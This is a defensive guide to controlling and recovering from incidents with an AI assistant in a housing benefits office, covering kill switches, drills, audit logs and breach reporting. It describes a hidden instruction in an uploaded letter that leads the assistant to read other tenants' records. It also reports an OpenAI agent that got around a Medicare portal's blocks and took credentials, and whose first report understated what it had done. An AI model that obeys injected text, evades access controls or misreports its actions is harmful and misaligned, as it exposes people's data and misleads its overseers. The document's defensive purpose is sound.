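Before organisations deploy an agent, the NCSC wants them to decide who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. This person must be able to act without a meeting, says Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. The Government of Canada asks for a named owner and a delegate who covers absences, but two people are too few for a portal that runs all night.

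In the housing office, any trained clerk or call-centre worker could use Levels 1 to 3. Level 4 affects other departments, so it could belong to a duty manager who is always on call, with a deputy who can act if the manager doesn't answer within five minutes. Managers should not punish someone for an honest mistake, or staff will hesitate next time. A disgruntled employee could misuse this wide access, but the harm would be interrupted service, and the log would show who caused it.

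The supplier may be the first to notice a fault that affects several customers. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should control the button when AI is part of a larger product. The supplier and the authority could both have the power to stop the housing assistant, but only the authority should be able to restart it. The contract should also require the supplier to tell the authority immediately when it stops the assistant, so that staff don't mistake the stop for a crash and try to restart it.

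The Government of Canada requires a pause and disable mechanism outside the agent or agentic system. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists, among possible agent types, a supervisor agent that triggers a rollback or kill switch when thresholds are breached. The two approaches are compatible if the supervisor only sends a signal and ordinary software outside the system does the stopping. A supervisor agent may catch a problem at night that no counter would detect, but hidden text can mislead it too. It should therefore be only one of several ways to trigger the switch, and it should not be able to block a human's stop or restart anything.

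### When the switch itself fails

Yue's phone did not work as a kill switch because the agent kept running on another machine after she sent her commands. The housing office would have the same problem if its stop button sent a message through the assistant's server and that server had frozen. The button should connect directly to the policy gate, the mail server and the case system. It should also work when the office's usual login service is down, for example through a separate account that staff use only in emergencies.

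Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, recommends controls that "fail closed", meaning that a broken control blocks the agent. One way to do this is to make the gate require a fresh "may run" message from a separate service every 30 seconds, rather than wait for an order to stop. If the message doesn't arrive, the gate refuses the assistant's calls and the mail server holds its email, so a cut cable or a crashed service also stops the assistant.

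This makes the portal less reliable. If the service that sends the messages works 99.9% of the time, its outages alone will turn the assistant off for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. That is acceptable for a housing portal with an ordinary form as a fallback, but it might not be for an agent that dispatches ambulances.

The agent could also interfere with the switch. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US agencies advise organisations to expect highly capable agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The advice is mainly for companies that train and test such systems, but the housing office can easily follow it too. The assistant's account should have no access to the switch, its settings or its logs.

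Staff need a way to stop the assistant if the switch doesn't work. A printed card could give the phone number of the hosting team, the name of the server to disconnect and the steps for blocking the assistant's mail account. After using the switch, staff should check the case system and the mail server for new activity from the assistant. If they still see activity, they should use the card.

### Serving people while the agent is off

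McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that organisations need a plan because a shutdown could disrupt their daily work. IT Brew reports that a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to halt them. If a supplier shut down the model behind the housing assistant, the portal would lose the assistant even if the housing office had not decided to stop it.

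The portal should replace the chat with a short notice and a form that doesn't use a language model, so people can still report a new address or upload evidence. If the RPA bot is working properly, the form can send it simple changes under a separate account that stays active when the assistant's account is off. If the bot has stopped too, the form stores each request with the date it arrived, so that nobody loses money because the office processed it late.

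If 5% of the day's 6,000 requests concern something urgent, such as a missing payment or an eviction notice, 300 people will need to talk to someone that day. At six minutes each, that takes 30 staff hours, or four people working a full day. Before it launches the assistant, the office should know who those four people are and whether they can still do the work by hand.

People who were using the assistant when it stopped also need to know what happened to their requests. Someone who has just typed a new address can't tell whether it was saved. The portal could look up the last completed action in the gate's log and display it in fixed wording, such as "We received your request but have not changed your address."

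### Who authorises a restart?

Releasing a kill switch should not restart the agent. Restarting should take a separate command from a person, because the fault may still be there after the alarm stops. Emergency stop buttons on machines must work the same way.

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, whose practices include verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume. Organisations should first confirm that monitoring, logs, network restrictions and the shutdown mechanism itself work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

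In the housing office, a duty manager could lift a Level 1 pause after a clerk has checked the repaired tool. For Levels 2 to 4, the agent's named owner and someone outside the team that runs it should both approve the restart in writing. The owner is under pressure to restore the service, so the second person should ask what has changed since the stop.

Before restarting the assistant, staff have to release or delete the old items in its queues. Otherwise, the frozen emails may go out and the assistant may work through a list of faulty jobs. Any approval from before the stop should also expire. The assistant can then return as read-only for a day, after which staff can restore one tool at a time with a low hourly limit.

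### Drills and the time to stop

A kill switch that nobody has tested may fail when staff need it. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a "stand-down drill" to check that agents have lost access and stopped working after being ordered to stand down. It recommends that organisations run the drill with agents working together, because tests of single agents can miss how a group behaves.

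Tsipursky describes a practical test in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a contractor. Someone withdraws permission halfway through. Staff then check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

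The Government of Canada suggests "time to pause" as one measure of whether controls work, but the result depends on how the term is defined. In an invented drill on test records, a clerk presses the switch at 10:00.

| Part of the system | Last activity | Time after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gate allows a call | 10:00:02 | 2 seconds |
| Mail server sends a message | 10:00:05 | 5 seconds |
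| RPA bot logs out | 10:00:24 | 24 seconds |
| Email provider accepts a test token | 10:04:50 | 4 minutes 50 seconds |
| Scheduled task copies new addresses | 22:00:00 | 12 hours |

The time to stop was 12 hours, because it must be measured until the last effect outside the agent, and nobody had connected the nightly task to the kill switch. A dashboard connected only to the gate would show a stop in two seconds. The observers would have missed the nightly task if they had gone home at 10:30, so a drill should last through at least one full cycle of scheduled jobs.

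The target time for stopping an agent depends on how quickly it can do harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers by agents in a cyber security test. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, Eurasia Review reports. An hour would be slow for a housing assistant that can send 40 emails a minute when no limit is set. The housing office might aim to block new tool calls and email within ten seconds, shut down the assistant within 30 seconds, and revoke the last access token within five minutes.

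A full drill every three months would be reasonable, with an extra one before launch and after any change to the agent's tools, model or login system. At least one drill a year should take place at night or on a weekend, when fewer people on duty know what to do. The staff who would press the button in a real incident should take part, without a specialist beside them.

Four successful drills a year are weak evidence that the switch is reliable. By the same calculation used for the agent's clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The office can get much better evidence by having software stop a test copy of the assistant every night and record the times, because 300 nights without a failure would lower that limit to about 1%. However, the nightly test covers only the machinery and won't reveal an out-of-date phone number for the duty manager.

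## What should the incident playbook say?

A kill switch prevents further damage, but staff still have to correct wrong addresses, recall emails and tell tenants if a stranger has seen their arrears. They have to do this by following the incident playbook, perhaps at night and without the colleague who built the housing assistant.

Security teams have written incident playbooks for decades, and their usual reference is a guide from the US standards institute NIST. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the guide's first revision since 2012. When the previous edition came out, incidents were fairly rare and a separate team usually dealt with them within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months and involves lawyers, press officers and the owners of the affected data. Nobody can write detailed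 steps for every situation, so the guide suggests covering the most common types of incident and the procedures staff would need urgently.

A housing office can't adopt its security team's plan unchanged, because the NIST guide covers only cybersecurity events. When the assistant misread the housing association's letter and changed 200 addresses too early, there was no attacker and every login was valid, so a security team could reasonably say the error was not its responsibility. The office should therefore define an incident by its effect, as any action by the agent that harmed someone or nearly did, or that staff can't explain.

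### Severity and roles

The severity levels below are for the invented housing office. They have names instead of numbers so that nobody confuses them with the risk tiers or the kill switch levels.

| Severity | Test | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Staff corrected the error before anyone relied on it | A wrong address, put right before any letter went out | The agent's owner reviews it by the next working day |
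| Serious | The error reached someone outside the office, or a payment or deadline is at risk | An email to the wrong landlord | An incident lead takes charge within 15 minutes |
| Critical | Someone may be in danger, many households may miss a payment, or an intruder may still have access | A violent former partner has seen a tenant's new address | As above, and the lead also phones the head of the authority, at any hour |

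The number of cases is a poor guide to severity. A single disclosed address can put a life at risk, which makes it more serious than five hundred duplicate confirmations. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival and suggest weighing factors such as the effect on services, the effect on data and how easily the organisation can recover. Staff who are unsure should start with the higher severity, as with the kill switch.

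| Role | Task | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Sets the severity, makes the decisions, keeps the timeline | Duty manager |
| Technical lead | Confirms the stop, copies the evidence, searches the log | Engineer on call |
| Case lead | Works out what each household needs and phones the urgent ones | Senior housing officer |
| Data protection officer | Advises on telling the regulator and the people affected | The authority's existing officer |
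| Communications lead | Writes to tenants and briefs the call centre and the press | Press officer |

Each role needs a named deputy, with phone numbers on paper in case the network is down. One person may have to fill two roles at night, but the lead shouldn't also search the log, because someone doing that loses track of the deadlines. The case lead matters most to tenants, because engineers can list the 38 households whose data leaked, but a housing officer is more likely to recognise that one of them is in hiding.

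Nelson and colleagues want the policy to state who may disconnect or shut down equipment, and want contracts to define what a supplier may do by itself.

### From the first minute to the first month

**First 15 minutes**

1. Whoever notices the fault stops the agent, choosing the higher level if unsure.
2. That person writes down the time and phones the duty manager, who becomes the incident lead or names one.
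3. The technical lead checks the case system and the mail server for new activity.
4. The technical lead suspends automatic deletion and copies the log, the conversations, the uploaded files, the agent's memory and the frozen queues.
5. The incident lead sets a provisional severity.
6. The incident lead holds anything the kill switch doesn't reach, such as tonight's post.

**First day**

1. The technical lead lists everyone affected and checks the list against a second source.
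2. The case lead phones people who could come to harm or lose money within days.
3. The data protection officer advises whether the office must notify the regulator, and the incident lead decides.
4. The incident lead tells the supplier what happened and asks it to keep its own logs.
5. The communications lead sends a first message to everyone else affected, even if the cause is still unknown.

**First month**

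1. The technical lead finds the cause and checks whether it affected other services.
2. The case lead repairs the consequences, such as a payment that stopped because a letter went astray.
3. The data protection officer sends the regulator any facts that were missing from the first notice.
4. The agent's owner and a second person approve a restart in stages.
5. The technical lead turns the incident into a permanent test.

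The playbook should tell staff to copy the evidence before they repair any records. Correcting an address may overwrite the value the bot wrote, which staff need to find the other cases. If a payment is due within the hour, the clerk can photograph the screen and then fix the record.

The technical steps resemble those in *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways attackers can reach AI agents. It recommends revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing connections, freezing its queues and saving a copy of its working environment. Its list of evidence is longer than for ordinary software because it includes the conversation, the documents the agent retrieved and the agent's memory. An investigator with only the tool calls can see that the agent searched for other tenants, but not which sentence prompted the search.

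An agent could in principle do some of this work itself. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which each rule has three parts: the tool that triggers a check, a plain-language description of the incident, and a remedy. After each step with that tool, the agent checks whether the description fits the situation. If it does, the agent carries out the remedy with its own tools, abandons the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans. For example, if the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it deletes the copy. In tests with three types of agent, the system detected more than 90% of incidents, and its success rates for repairing them and preventing a repeat exceeded 95%.

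An agent that handles its own incidents can react within one step, which no clerk can do. But the model that caused the incident also has to detect it, so hidden text that misled it the first time might mislead it again. The remedies also need tools that delete and change things, which a housing office has good reason to withhold. Deleting the copied file also removes evidence. The tested agents wrote code, controlled a body in a physical or simulated environment, or operated a computer, and none of them managed benefit claims. The office could still use the three-part format for its own playbook, with ordinary software doing the checks and staff carrying out the remedies. A person could also review the prevention rule the agent suggests and adopt it if it makes sense.

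### A log that can answer questions

Staff can't list the people affected unless the office recorded the right details beforehand. For the housing assistant, each tool call could produce one log entry with these fields:

| Field | Why staff need it |
|---|---|
| Time, from one clock shared by all systems | To put events in order |
| Task number, and the parent task's number | To find work that the agent passed to a sub-agent |
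| Agent identity, and the person it acted for | To spot access to someone else's case |
| Tool, and its version | To connect errors with a software update |
| Parameters, including the old and new values | To find wrong changes and reverse them |
| The policy gate's answer, and the rule behind it | To see which check failed |
| Approver, time of approval, and a copy of the approval screen | To see what the clerk could have noticed |
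| Versions of the model, the standing instructions and the tier table | To narrow down when the fault began |
| Records opened, and a fingerprint of each uploaded file | To trace where data came from |
| Result from the receiving system | To separate attempted actions from completed ones |

The version fields are easy to forget. If errors appeared on Friday and the fields show that the supplier replaced the model on Wednesday, staff know to start with Wednesday's cases. The office should also store the full text that the model received before it made each change or sent each message. If the supplier still offers that version, an engineer can then run the text through it 100 times to see how often the error occurs.

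The policy gate and the tool wrappers should write the log entries, because the model's own description of its actions may be wrong. They should send each entry to a separate system that the agent can't reach, through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them.

A hash chain makes later tampering visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. The code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

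code(n) = hash(code(n − 1), entry(n))

If someone alters entry 500 in a hash-chained log, its code and all the codes after it no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the office should copy the newest code to another department every night. A hash chain also can't reveal actions that were never logged, so staff have to find those by comparing the log with the mail server and the case system.

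Storage is cheap enough to keep all this. If 6,000 requests a day produce five tool calls each, and each log entry takes up two kilobytes, the log grows by 60 megabytes a day, or about 22 gigabytes a year. The stored model inputs take up more space, but an office server can still hold them easily. Privacy is the bigger concern. The log contains every tenant's old and new addresses, including those of people in hiding, so a thief would find it more useful than many case files. Only the people investigating an incident should be able to read it, and the system should record each time they do.

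### Thirty-eight rent statements

In the first of three invented incidents, a landlord phones at 11:20 on a Tuesday. She has received an email about her tenant with a stranger's rent statement attached. The assistant drafted the email and a clerk approved and sent it, but the approval screen showed only the text. The drafting tool has been attaching the statement from the previous letter in the queue since a software update on Monday evening.

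The call is the trigger, and a suspected disclosure calls for Level 3, which stops the assistant and its queued work. That isn't enough here, because clerks send these letters from their own accounts. The incident lead also has to tell them to stop sending drafts that are already finished. The technical lead then searches for every letter whose attachment belongs to a different case:

```
SELECT letter_no, recipient, letter_case, attachment_case
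FROM   sent_letters
WHERE  sent_at >= time_of_update
AND    attachment_case <> letter_case
```

The search finds 38 letters. The technical lead repeats it with a start date one month earlier, because the update is only the suspected cause. If the second search finds older letters, the update is not the cause and the list is longer.

Staff can't recall the emails, so the compensating action is to ask each landlord to delete the attachment and confirm in writing. The request must not name the tenant or include the statement again. Some landlords won't answer, and the office should assume they still have the statements. Meanwhile, the case lead checks the 38 files for anyone at particular risk. One belongs to a woman who has asked the office to keep her address secret. The office phones her within the hour and may have to pay for her to stay somewhere else.

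The other tenants receive this message:

> On Tuesday we sent your rent statement to another tenant's landlord by mistake. It showed your name, address, rent and arrears. We have asked the landlord to delete it. Your payments have not changed. If this could put you at risk, please call us straight away on the number printed on your last letter from us.

The message contains no link, because fraudsters copy such notices. It also omits the phrase "may have been affected", which would leave readers wondering whether the message applies to them.

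Before restarting the tool, the office changes the approval screen to show the attachment and adds a check that blocks a letter if the two case numbers differ. The technical lead then sends 100 letters for invented tenants to test mailboxes, deliberately giving ten of them the wrong attachment. The check has to block exactly those ten. A test with only correct letters would pass even if the check were switched off.

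### Six hundred wrong addresses

The second invented incident builds up slowly. Each night the RPA bot copies about 30 address changes from the waiting list into the old case system. An update shifts the list's address column down one row, so every tenant gets the new address of the person above. The bot's wrapper reads each field back after saving but finds no fault, because the bot has typed exactly what the list contains, and after 20 nights about 600 cases are wrong.

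The playbook is triggered when a tenant brings in a letter addressed to a stranger, an hour after another tenant phoned about the same thing. The duty manager doesn't yet know whether the assistant, the list or the bot is at fault, so chooses Level 2, which blocks all changes and outgoing messages. The print room isn't connected to the kill switch, so someone has to walk over and stop that day's post. Once the technical lead has traced the fault to the list, the office can drop to Level 1 and pause only the address tool.

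The log contains both the address the tenant asked for and the address the bot wrote:

```
SELECT case_no, requested_address, written_address, current_address
FROM   address_log
WHERE  written_at >= time_of_update
AND    written_address <> requested_address
```

The correct value for each record is the address the tenant requested. Restoring the previous value would be a mistake, because that is the home the tenant has just left. Suppose 520 of the 600 records still contain what the bot wrote. Software can change those to the requested address. Another 55 need no change because somebody has already entered the requested address by hand. The last 25 contain a third address, perhaps because the tenant has moved again, so a clerk has to look at each one.

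Staff can check the list against the people who call to complain. If 19 of the first 20 callers are on it, it covers roughly 95% of the cases, and the true total is closer to 630 than to 600. Twenty callers are too few for a precise estimate, but one missing person is enough to show that the search was incomplete. The technical lead should investigate that person's case next.

Dealing with the consequences takes more work than correcting the records. A second search finds 140 letters posted to the wrong addresses, 35 of which set a deadline. Eight households didn't reply in time and lost their payments. The office has to restart those payments, pay what it owes and set new deadlines that run from the date of the new letters. If a tenant fell behind with the rent, the office can offer to write to the landlord and accept the blame.

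The message to tenants needs some thought about where to send it, since the address on file is the problem. The office should use the portal, the verified email address and a letter to the address the tenant requested:

> From 3 to 22 March our records showed the wrong address for you. We have corrected it. Some of your letters may have gone to another household, and we are sending them again with new deadlines. If you have lost a payment because of this, we will pay it. If you have received somebody else's letter, please return it to us.

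Before the restart, the technical lead runs all 600 original requests through a copy of the system and compares each result with the tenant's request. The wrapper now makes the same comparison in live use, so a faulty list can't cause the same error again. On the first live night, the bot changes ten addresses, and a clerk must check them before it continues.

### A document that opened other people's files

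The third invented incident depends on two earlier mistakes. A contractor connected the staff search tool to the housing assistant for a test and accidentally put it in Tier 1, and a database upgrade removed the limits on which rows the assistant can read. At 21:14 on a Thursday, a tenant uploads a letter containing a hidden instruction to find the details of everyone in her street, and the assistant runs the search.

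A circuit breaker trips when the assistant opens any record outside the user's own case. It restricts the assistant to public guidance, but a single search has already returned 40 records. The duty manager raises the incident to Level 3. Because this looks like an attack, the technical lead first revokes the credentials and cuts the network links.

```
SELECT session_no, record_no, shown_on_screen
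FROM   read_log
WHERE  read_at >= time_of_upgrade
AND    authorised_for_session = FALSE
```

The last line keeps genuine advice workers out of the results. The search finds 43 records, three more than the alert, because a second user was uploading a similar letter at the same moment. Searching for the effect of an attack is safer than searching for the document that caused it. A search for the first letter's fingerprint would have missed the three extra records because the attacker had changed one word, which changed the fingerprint.

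Staff shouldn't paste the letter into an office AI tool to get a summary, because the hidden text may mislead that tool as well. They also shouldn't accuse the tenant, who may have received the letter from the attacker and passed it on in good faith.

Of the 43 records, the assistant displayed 12 in the chat. The other 31 entered the model's input but never appeared on the screen. The people behind the 12 face a greater risk, because somebody outside the office may have copied their details. For the 31, the office asks the supplier to delete the text from its servers once the investigators have a copy. As a compensating action, the office phones all 43 tenants before it changes their bank details during the next two months, since a fraudster with the right details could pose as any of them. The 12 receive this message:

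> On Thursday evening another user of our portal saw your name, phone number and street because of a fault. We have fixed the fault. For the next two months we will phone you before we change your bank details. We will never ask for your password.

The restart test repeats the attack 100 times on invented tenants, with the original letter and with reworded versions. The office passes only if no record outside the case reaches the model, whether or not the model tries to search. The technical lead should run the test once with the policy gate switched off and once with the database limits switched off, because a run with both on would hide a fault in either. *SoK* recommends turning incidents into regression tests, which engineers repeat after every change. These letters should be included in those tests.

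### Reporting duties and their deadlines

All three incidents probably count as personal data breaches under the GDPR. Its definition covers accidental alteration as well as disclosure, so the 600 wrong addresses could qualify even without the misdirected letters.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The authority tells the data protection regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Unless a risk to people is unlikely |
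| GDPR, Article 33 | A supplier that handles the data tells the authority | Without undue delay | Every personal data breach |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The authority tells the people affected | Without undue delay | If a high risk to them is likely |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system tells the national market surveillance authority | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious incidents, in practice from 2 December 2027 for benefits systems |

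The 72 hours include nights and weekends. If the landlord's call at 11:20 on Tuesday makes the office aware of the breach, the deadline is 11:20 on Friday. An office that learns of a breach on a Friday afternoon has to notify by Monday afternoon, so the data protection officer needs a deputy who works weekends. Article 33 allows the authority to supply information in stages, so the first notice can be incomplete. A late notice must give reasons for the delay. The authority also has to keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report.

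Article 34 sets no deadline in hours. The woman with the secret address should be told at once, while the office can reasonably take a day to check the facts before telling the others. Some of them may not meet the high-risk test, but telling them is still sensible, because they can watch for misuse and the call centre will hear fewer rumours.

Article 73 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so the delay to the high-risk rules postpones it too. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A housing authority that builds its own assistant on a commercial model may therefore be the provider. If it only uses somebody else's system, it must inform the provider immediately, and also the authorities, when it identifies a serious incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to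 health or property, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. It is unclear whether eight wrongly stopped housing payments would qualify. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the later search for causes, which is another reason to copy everything before repairing anything.

Setting a deadline doesn't guarantee prompt notices. Australian law gives agencies 30 days to assess a suspected data breach. Services Australia, which runs the country's benefits and public health insurance, missed that limit in 2022–23 and 2023–24, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, a report on a national audit. Between July 2019 and June 2025, it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches in the required time. Its privacy incidents rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, which may explain at least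 part of the problem.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In September 2026, the same agency received notice that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance program. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had given it a research question about spending on medicines. When the portal refused some requests, the agent found a way around the blocks. Ministers said the portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

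Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed the sequence from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early reports dated the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California when it happened in Australia.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
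| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | Testers confirm the flaw, the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, and the portal goes offline at 6 pm | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

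OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to discover what its model had done and at least another 29 to tell anyone. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age quotes him as concluding that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and to do so through all the right channels.

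Early notices will contain mistakes. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports a later OpenAI statement that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Early notice was still the better choice, but recipients should take "no evidence" to mean only that nobody has found any yet. Changing the passwords and keys on the affected system straight away takes little effort and doesn't depend on the sender being right.

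Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations give outsiders a way to report incidents, monitor the reports carefully and take them seriously. Services Australia had an inbox for such reports and checked it every day. But the email arrived at night, staff found it about 35 hours later, and validation began after the weekend. A housing office could set up an automatic reply with an emergency phone number that reaches the duty manager at any hour. It could also have software forward any message that mentions access to live data to the on-call engineer. The forwarding will produce false alarms, because such inboxes receive a lot of junk.

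The portal stayed online for almost 100 hours after staff first read the email. They understandably wanted to confirm the flaw first, since otherwise any prankster with a convincing message could shut down a public service. A sensible rule would weigh the harm from a pause against the harm if the report is true. Researchers can do without a statistics portal for a weekend, so a plausible report should be enough to take it offline. A portal through which people receive their rent needs a quick check first, and the office should have someone available to do that check, even on a Saturday.

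Staff rated the incident as low in impact, which was fair for the data involved. But it took nine days from the first email before the national coordinator could ask whether the same agent had visited other agencies. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between escalation, which means adding people or time, and elevation, which means involving more senior managers. A minor incident may need little escalation but a lot of elevation. The housing office's playbook could list facts that require a call to the head of the authority whatever the severity, such as an outside AI agent in its systems or a fault that other offices may share.

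The agency also relied on OpenAI, the intruding agent's owner, to tell it about the breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, and Cyprus Mail reports that the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had missed it. Controls on a housing office's own agent would not protect it from someone else's. The office also has to monitor its older systems for unusual outside access and keep the access logs long enough to investigate a late report. In September, Services Australia was reviewing logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. An office that deletes its logs after 60 days couldn't have made that check, because the notice came on day 83. Keeping them for a year would be safer.

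Services Australia had already agreed to ten recommendations in an earlier review of cyber incident management by the national audit office, ANAO. ANAO also found that 82% of the government bodies it counted reported in self-assessments that they had an incident response plan.

The prime minister accepted all 18 recommendations from the government's own review of the Medicare incident on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a new AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting by a fixed deadline, including for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system's users or developers did not intend. Another is to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses early, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia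 AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that agencies would also get clearer rules on reporting and escalating incidents.

News reports differ on how firm the reporting requirement is. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. Ministers have announced that they intend to legislate, but the legislation is not due in parliament until 2027. The review's findings remain unpublished, so outsiders don't know why the portal's monitoring failed. OpenAI and Anthropic told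 the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and Anthropic said it would already notify the authorities within days.

A housing office can use its contract, without waiting for the law, to require its supplier to phone the duty manager within 24 hours of any suspected incident and then send written updates. Services Australia couldn't have relied on such a clause, because the agent in its portal came from research OpenAI was doing for itself.
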